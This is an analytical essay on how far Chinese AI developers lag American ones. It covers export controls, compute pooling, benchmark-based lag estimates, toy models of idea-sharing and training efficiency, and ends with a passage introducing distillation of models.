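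The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources on the early effects at Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. They say Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Moonshot may keep some access, because the rule requires licences but doesn't ban the business outright, and some operators will probably evade it. Even if the interval grows, Moonshot may not fall six months further behind, because each release might be a larger step.

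The market may already be adjusting. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% in the first weeks of November, to $7.19 an hour, though this could have other causes. Data centres in Asia were also looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If American developers take over chips that Chinese developers were renting, the lead will widen by more than the Chinese loss alone, because American developers will also gain compute.

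### When a follower pools its chips

China could make up for some of its shortage by giving most of its chips to one developer. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15%. Starting in 2026, China moves chips into a national project until the project holds 10% of the world total. American chips remain split among competing companies, and the largest American project has 15–20%. The United States therefore has five times as many chips as China, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as many as China's.

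Whether China could match the biggest American project by pooling its chips depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute and on how much each side pools. At 5 to 1, China must pool a share of its chips five times as large as the share held by the American project, so matching a project with 20% of American chips would take all of China's. At the 9 to 1 ratio Parrack reports, pooling everything would give China the equivalent of about 11% of American compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 10–15% of the world's AI compute, which is 13–20% of the American total if the United States still has three-quarters of the world's. China would then be somewhat behind OpenAI even after pooling everything. A state project with no customers to serve could still match OpenAI's research, because OpenAI spends much of its compute on running models for its users.

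China would find it harder to pool its compute than AI Futures Project assumes. The project itself calls its assumptions conservative, because they have China centralising nearly all of its compute within about two years while the United States barely centralises at all. China's compute is spread across several makes of chip and competing companies, and Beijing can't easily seize the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In 2022 China began the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to share compute across the country much as a grid shares electricity. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, a measure of computing speed. By CSIS's count, five American developers had about 30 times that in 2024. CSIS suspects that Beijing may have chosen a modest target to avoid alarming Washington.

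CSIS expects China's pooling of chips to work for a few years and then fail. China can assemble a few hundred thousand chips from imports, smuggling and its own factories, but training a single frontier model may take millions by 2030. Training one model across many distant data centres could help, though CSIS thinks this would require technical breakthroughs.

Even when pooling succeeds, a government can protect one important training run only by taking chips from everything else. For this reason Heim, writing for RAND, argues that export controls hurt a country's whole AI industry more than any single run. Each developer also spreads its fixed costs over fewer customers, which makes its services more expensive and leaves it less to reinvest. A Chinese model that equals the best American one is therefore poor evidence that export controls have failed.

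Heim adds that controls may eventually affect single runs too, because larger clusters of weaker chips need more power and are harder to operate. Reporting by The Business Times gives some support to both parts of the argument. Moonshot expects to release models less often, as a general shortage should cause it to do. Z.ai is having trouble with one particular model, the unreleased GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters (or weights). Safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and one source said the new rule could delay it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

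## How a lead in capability is measured, in months and in unshared ideas

Analysts estimate how many months one AI developer is behind another by comparing their models' test results. They give both sides' models the same tests, turn the results into a score for each model, and count the months since the leader's models first reached the follower's current best score. Each step involves choices, and estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from about a month to nearly a year.

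### From test scores to months

Averaging a model's results on different benchmarks (standard tests) would be misleading, because some are much harder than others and few models take all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then predicts the model's score:

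score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means the benchmark separates models of nearly equal ability. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag American ones by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, by which time the lag had reached 14 months. From 2023 to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

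A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months. The estimated lag will be much shorter just after a big Chinese release than it was the day before.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method with benchmarks in five domains. On its scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half the tasks, a model 200 points ahead of it would solve three-quarters. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. This is twice the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026. But CAISI tested a single model, while Epoch AI tracked the best open-weight model at each point,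 and the two organizations used different tests.

### How far behind Kimi K3 was

The disagreement grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best American models, in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

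The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 was behind on two indexes. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. That score placed Kimi K3, released on 16 July, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March).

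More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The ECI also covers subjects where Kimi K3 is weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested cyberattacks, biology or advanced mathematics.

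The ECI estimate has a 90% confidence interval of about 154 to 158 points. By Epoch AI's scores, American models reached the bottom of that range by December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the lag could have been from about three to seven months.

When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, it was clearly behind the strongest models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. The other test was a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed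 the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven.

These results are preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relies on the V8 test alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. The two institutes published scores rather than a lag in months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire interprets the assessment as placing Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber, and he estimates that China is six to eight months behind overall.

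A small gap in test scores can still be a gap of many months. Suppose the best American model scores 90% on a test and the best Chinese model 87%. If American scores have been rising by half a point a month, China is six months behind. A lag like this could exist even though Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as reported in State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, found that the performance gap between the two countries has effectively closed.

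| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025, on the ECI | 4 to 14, average 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026, on the ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, five domains | About 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
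| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Kimi K3 and American models in cyber | About 6 |
| Freedom Frequency | Chinese and American AI, November 2026 | 6 to 9 |

The highest figures from late 2026 partly reflect expectations. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports one sign of a slowdown, which is that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has delayed its next model. But a delay will increase the measured lag only once American models have moved further ahead.

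### What a lag in months leaves out

Developers often have a model for some time before they release it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, which was stronger than the public models of the time, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The LessWrong thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* begins with an estimate of less than two months, based on Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. A reply raises the estimate to about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished Kimi K2.6 only weeks before releasing it. If American developers wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese developers wait two weeks, a five-month gap between releases means a gap of seven and a half months between finished models.

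Unreleased models matter even more for how long the follower needs to catch up. Kimi K3 is well below Mythos Preview, so counting Mythos does not change how long ago American models were at Kimi K3's level. But if Chinese progress continues at its recent pace, scaling01 expects Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level only in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. This is about twice the lag that the same analysis finds by looking backwards, but it is much less certain because that pace may change.

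Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. gleech, in *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, suspects that Chinese models do less well on tasks they have not seen, and notes that one of them, Yi, did worse on fresh data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises a similar concern about models trained by distillation. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its preliminary ECI score is exactly on the Chinese trend line. On that reading, Kimi K3 continued China's steady progress and did not show that China had suddenly caught up.

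Most of these scores also don't account for what a task costs. Axios reports that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, while McGuire notes that it cost more per token (a short piece of text) than some versions of the American flagships. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A model that is 40% cheaper per token costs the same per task if it uses two-thirds more tokens. scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American competitors.

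The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run, which is why Parrack puts more weight on the ninefold lead in compute. If the follower's model also needed twice as much compute per task, the leader could do 18 times as much work, even if the measured lag were zero.

The amount of progress in a month also varies. By scaling01's estimate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would let it handle tasks eight times as long.

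### A lead counted in ideas

Kokotajlo overlooked this difference when he first argued that a leader could keep its lead while AI progress sped up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains the mistake with a toy model in which several projects look for ideas. A project that finds an idea can hoard it or share it with everyone, though others may still discover a hoarded idea for themselves. Each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use.

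Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and a project working with only its own ideas doubles them every year. The follower is then one year behind. If neither shares any ideas, the leader has 400 a year later and the follower has 200. The lead in ideas has doubled, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

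Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. In the first year the leader gains 200 ideas, 180 from public research and 20 of its own. The follower gets the same 180 and finds 10 of its own, half as many as the leader because it started with half as many ideas. Repeating this for three years gives the following results, with the time lead measured backwards, as in the benchmark comparisons.

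| Year | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas, all hoarded | Lead | Follower's ideas, 90% public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 ideas, 12 months | 290 | 110 ideas, 5.6 months |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 ideas, 12 months | 679 | 121 ideas, 2.8 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 ideas, 12 months | 1,467 | 133 ideas, 1.5 months |

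With 90% of new ideas public, the lead in ideas still grows slightly, but the lead in time almost disappears because public ideas speed up the follower as well as the leader. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small part of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through a fast AI transition is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

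Kokotajlo still thinks that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The toy model alone does not support this. If the leader in the example above finds 30% of its new ideas itself, its lead after three years is 2.6 months instead of 1.5, which is still less than the 3.6 months (0.3 years) that he considers the shortest decisive lead. A longer initial lead or a larger share of the research could change the result.

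One commenter suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that this might be so, and that a model built on it would probably be better than his. But a lead in ideas can be measured as a number or as a percentage. In the last row of the table, when 90% are public, the leader has 133 more ideas than the follower, up from 100 at the start, but its percentage lead has fallen from 100% to 9%. The leader has lost most of its advantage if domination requires being better at almost everything, but the advantage may have grown if a few secret ideas are enough, such as a reliable way into other countries' computer networks.

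Another participant in the discussion contrasted a broad advantage with a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in one important capability. Kimi K3's test results show how uneven a lead can be. In the same month, it beat the best American models at front-end coding but completed none of the 41 browser attacks. An overall lag in months averages over such differences, so it could hide a large gap in the one capability that mattered.

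Kokotajlo expects spying to speed up less than research. In the example with 90% public ideas, the leader finds 20 ideas of its own in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third. If the follower can steal 20 ideas a year, it could take all of the first year's ideas but only a quarter of the third year's. Kokotajlo thinks this difference makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but does not know whether it would make up for the lead getting shorter in time. The difference would matter less if a single theft could take many ideas at once, as stealing a model's weights might.

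The toy model also leaves out compute. China's measured lag has stayed within a fairly narrow range, whereas the example with mostly public ideas predicts that it would shrink quickly. One possible explanation is that American developers keep most of their important ideas secret. But they also have far more chips to find and test new ideas, which could offset much of what competitors learn from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively attributes the stable lag to a compute gap that has not changed much.

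### What would happen if the leader slowed down

Some safety researchers want American developers to slow their most advanced work ("pacing"), even without an agreement with China. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that it is more useful to ask how large the gap between American and Chinese capabilities would be if the United States did this. They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and American-derived ones, which come from sources such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models.

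Suppose the follower is eight months behind and the leader works at half speed for a year. The leader then makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at full speed. If the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, the follower makes 12 months of progress and the gap shrinks to two months. If half of its speed depends on the leader's, it makes nine months of progress and the gap shrinks to five. If all of it does, the gap stays at eight. The lag measured today is eight months in all three cases, so it isn't enough to predict how much of its lead the leader would lose by slowing down.

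The leader might also use the pause to cut off its help to the follower. If half the follower's speed depends on the leader, losing all of that help would leave it with six months of progress in the year, the same as the leader, so the gap would not shrink. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to the follower's speed and is relatively easy to fix.

A real slowdown would be more complicated than this arithmetic. A follower eight months behind still has eight months of American results to learn from, so the leader's slowdown might not affect it for some time. But catching up is usually easier than going first, because the leader has already shown what works, so even a follower with its own chips and researchers would probably slow down as it approached the frontier.

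The crucial number is therefore the share of China's progress that is homegrown, and nobody has measured it well. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American developers, and he thinks China is becoming more dependent on American technology. This suggests that the American-derived share is large, but doesn't establish its size. Moonshot reportedly expects that its releases would take at least twice as long without overseas compute, which gives a rough indication. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would then progress at half its present speed or less, even if it could still distil American models.

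## Whether cheaper training helps followers or leaders more

A follower that can't get more chips can still build better AI if it gets more out of each chip. Training has become much cheaper in this sense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But the leader can use cheaper training too, so falling costs don't automatically help the follower catch up.

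### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute, and compute produces performance, by which they mean something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts text. If i is the money invested, f_h converts money into compute and f_a converts compute into performance, then performance p is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

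Training gets cheaper as both hardware and methods improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given ImageNet score every nine months.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets better performance from a given budget.

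Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers and a "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can reach that level. After one round of improvements a large investor can, and for a while it is the only developer with Capability X. After the next round a company with a moderate budget can reach the level too, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investor's models are far better and may have capabilities that nobody else has.

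The example assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that all of them get each improvement at the same time, and that each can use only the models it trains itself.

### How long the follower has to wait

Pilz and colleagues don't calculate how long each developer waits, but their assumptions make this easy. Suppose that better methods multiply the value of a unit of compute by g each year, and that the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. The follower can match the leader's current model once better methods have made its own compute worth R times as much. That takes t years, where g^t = R, so:

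lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly gain from better methods at about sixfold. At that rate, if the leader has nine times as much compute, Parrack's ratio for the United States and China, the lag is ln 9 / ln 6 = 1.23 years, or about 15 months. If the leader has 3.5 times as much, Parrack's ratio for leading laboratories, the lag is about 8 months.

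Because the time lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, even an enormous lead in compute gives a fairly modest lead in time. A developer with a 900,000th of the leader's compute would be about 7.7 years behind, only about six times as far behind as a developer with a ninth.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag at 3.5 to 1 | Lag at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 20 months | 36 months |
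| 2.8-fold | 15 months | 26 months |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 11 months |
| 36-fold | 4 months | 7 months |

The right value of g is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 230 models and estimated that methods improved 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains.

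The last row shows what would happen if sixfold progress became twice as fast. The lag halves, although the leader still has the same multiple of the follower's compute. Each month would contain twice as much progress, so the leader's model would be as far ahead of the follower's as before. A shrinking lag in months therefore doesn't by itself show that the leader is losing its advantage. Progress may already be speeding up in this way to some extent, since Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), estimates that AI has roughly doubled the speed of AI research.

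### Rising budgets, secret methods and ceilings

In practice, budgets grow. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over twenty times as much as GPT-3. If the leader doubles its compute every year while the follower adds none, a 9 to 1 ratio becomes 18 to 1 after a year. With sixfold yearly gains from better methods, the follower's lag grows from 15 months to 19, and by almost five months every year after that.

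If both developers add compute at the same rate, the lag gets shorter, because the follower can then reach the leader's old models with extra chips as well as better methods. Suppose both increase their training compute fivefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with better methods, this makes the follower's effective compute grow thirtyfold a year, so a 9 to 1 compute ratio means a lag of just under 8 months.

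Followers also don't get every new method immediately. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrets to spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. In the formula, the delay adds to the lag, so if methods reach the follower six months late, an 8-month lag becomes 14 months. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper computing than their competitors can buy.

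Even the general idea behind a method may take a long time to have its full effect at other developers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The same method may have improved Anthropic's models more than a year later, or Anthropic may have sped up because AI agents had begun to help with its research. The data are too sparse to decide between these explanations.

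A performance ceiling helps the follower. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute can hardly do better. There may also be a practical ceiling, where performance still improves but nobody benefits. For example, a voice assistant that has to recognise twenty commands is no more useful if it can also recognise rare words. Diminishing returns also help the follower, though not as much, because each further increase in compute gives the leader a smaller improvement.

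A leader that reaches a ceiling can sometimes keep its position, because it may already have tied customers to its products or used its early profits to bring down costs. Pilz and colleagues also note that a small advantage can be worth a great deal in a zero-sum contest. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case. Contests between countries are often like this, so the leader might dominate even with only slightly better AI.

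### The case that the lead fades

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually wipe out most of the leader's advantage. They measure performance by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Their equation for the loss L of a model trained with C operations (single steps of arithmetic) comes from earlier scaling research:

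L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Everything above the floor shrinks as compute grows, but slowly.

They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both start with that budget, and for both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year.

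With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute, and to about 0.01 after twenty. The timing depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older scaling law, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

Measured in time, however, the meek developer never catches up. After ten years it would need another nine to match the leader's current model, and this wait gets longer every year. Both results are correct because the years between the two models make less and less difference to the loss.

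The gap closes faster for people who run models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality falls at least ninefold a year. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times as large, which developers would normally train with a hundred times as much compute. Before long, a user with a small budget can run the best model available. A country could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself.

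The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models on a multiple-choice benchmark. But in a comparison by model size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

The argument's relevance to future AI depends on whether loss is the right measure. There is a limit to how well a model can predict human text, but AI can also learn by trying to solve problems, and may acquire skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain about such cases. They also note that in competitive games, a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep increasing its lead over its opponent.

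Fogelson and colleagues have since worked out that, on a measure with no ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), provided that growth is reasonably smooth. Squaring the compute, from 10^13 to 10^26 operations, raises log(log C) by only 0.69. Capability indexes estimated from many benchmarks have risen much faster, roughly in proportion to log C. On an index like that, a constant ninefold lead in compute gives a constant lead in capability, and the capability lead grows if the compute ratio does.

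This lead may still be modest. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. By the same formula, nine times as much compute reduces errors by 29%. That makes little difference to a single question, but errors add up over a long job. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps completes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. With 29% fewer mistakes, it does so 49% of the time.

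### The case that better methods favour the largest developers

So far we have assumed that the yearly gain g is the same for everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find that it was probably much larger for developers with more compute. Several of these researchers also worked on *Meek Models*, which assumes that everyone gains equally.

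They began with a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. With generous estimates for changes they didn't test, the total gain was still less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had found.

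The reason seems to be that the biggest improvements save more at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated this to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
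|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Using a better balance of model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that ten years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would bring. So small developers have gained far less from better methods than large ones.

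The total is uncertain because the experiments used very small models, and the extrapolation covers roughly a millionfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years, though they said this might be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute. The two estimates of total progress still differ by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data or many small improvements.

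These results matter a lot for the gap between a corporation and a hobbyist, but probably not for the gap between the United States and China. If the gain rises steadily on a logarithmic scale from 20-fold at 10^16 operations to 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute would have gained about 1,500-fold. That is less than half the leader's gain, but the difference built up over 11 years, and at that rate it would add only a month or two to a 15-month lag.

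Scale also affects how to estimate g, which in the lag formula should measure the gain over methods the follower already uses. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern models can seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A follower that already uses transformers would gain nothing from that progress.

Davidson thinks that AI companies mostly avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the previous year's methods. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 3×10^25 operations in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the gain is about threefold. If the company had kept its 2025 compute budget of 10^25 operations, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is the right one for a follower that can't add compute. At a 9 to 1 compute ratio,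 using it raises the follower's estimated lag from 24 months to 29.

Having less compute may also make it harder to discover good methods. A method that is valuable at large scale can look useless in a small experiment, so a developer with few chips might abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow progress in methods. If so, export controls would reduce the efficiency of China's training as well as its scale. But a follower that learns which methods worked for the leader can skip much of this search, so secrecy is again important.

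### What the models of 2026 show

Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that its training runs were smaller than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better methods have contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities.

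In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and guesses that one of the mid-sized Opus models needed about 25,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 40 times that many abroad. If both figures are right, Chinese developers already have enough chips for training runs of that size but lack Anthropic's methods.

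Cheaper training makes secret methods more valuable to the leader and leaks more harmful. A stolen method is of little use to a company without a giant cluster if frontier models require one, but many companies could use it at once if they require only 25,000 chips. Anthropic seems to think it has such methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

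But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because developers spend much of their compute on the experiments that lead to better methods. A company might use 100 units of compute to find a method that reduces the final run from 10 units to 2. A follower that has to find the method itself needs about as much compute as the leader did, while one that learns it from a former employee needs only 2 units.

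OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first stage of training, show that the leader's progress can also speed up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a measure of loss for 13 models on code that OpenAI had written and kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this measure fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times.

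That fits poorly with the argument in *Meek Models*. Its equation implies that a leader's loss should fall more and more slowly if its compute and methods improve at a steady rate. OpenAI's loss instead fell faster, so either its compute or methods improved unusually quickly or the measurement is misleading. The leader's advantage could still fade eventually, but perhaps much later than the equation suggests.

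*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and extra compute all at once. This fits the data well, because there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes. A one-off catch-up would not continue at the same rate. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

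Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. The later stages of training include reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored only 137 to o3's 149. Two developers could therefore have equal losses while one had much better AI.

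Reasoning models also shift some of the cost from training to inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made the models much more expensive to run. A follower can copy the idea, but needs many more chips to serve the same number of users.

### Whether Chinese developers are more efficient

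The formula can be used to check whether China gets more out of its chips. Wang puts China six to nine months behind. With sixfold yearly gains, an American compute advantage of 3.5 to 1 gives a lag of about 8 months, which would explain China's position without any special efficiency. At 9 to 1 the predicted lag is 15 months, so to be only seven or eight months behind, Chinese developers would have to get about three times as much out of each unit of compute as their American competitors.

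It is unclear which ratio is right, but 3.5 to 1 is probably better for comparing the quality of single models, because no developer uses a whole country's chips. Even 9 to 1 gives a lag of only about 8 months if both sides increase their training compute fivefold a year. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new American methods immediately. If they learn them several months late, they must be making up the time in some other way.

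There is little direct evidence that Chinese developers use compute efficiently. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4 performs as well as models about three to four times its size, but training a small model on more data can take as much compute as training a large one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a reason to economise, but distillation can also make a model look cheap, because another developer paid to train the stronger model it learned from.

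## Copying a model from its answers: distillation

Distillation gives a follower some of the results of the leader's training without the leader's chips, weights or methods. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. In 2026 American companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of using tens of thousands of fake accounts to distil American models without permission.

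### How a developer distils a model

A follower usually starts with its own base model, trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. It writes prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming, and sends them to the teacher in bulk. It then discards the poor answers and trains its model to produce the good ones. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes down before it answers, are especially valuable because they show how to reach an answer. The follower can also use the teacher to generate thousands of new exercises to train its model on.

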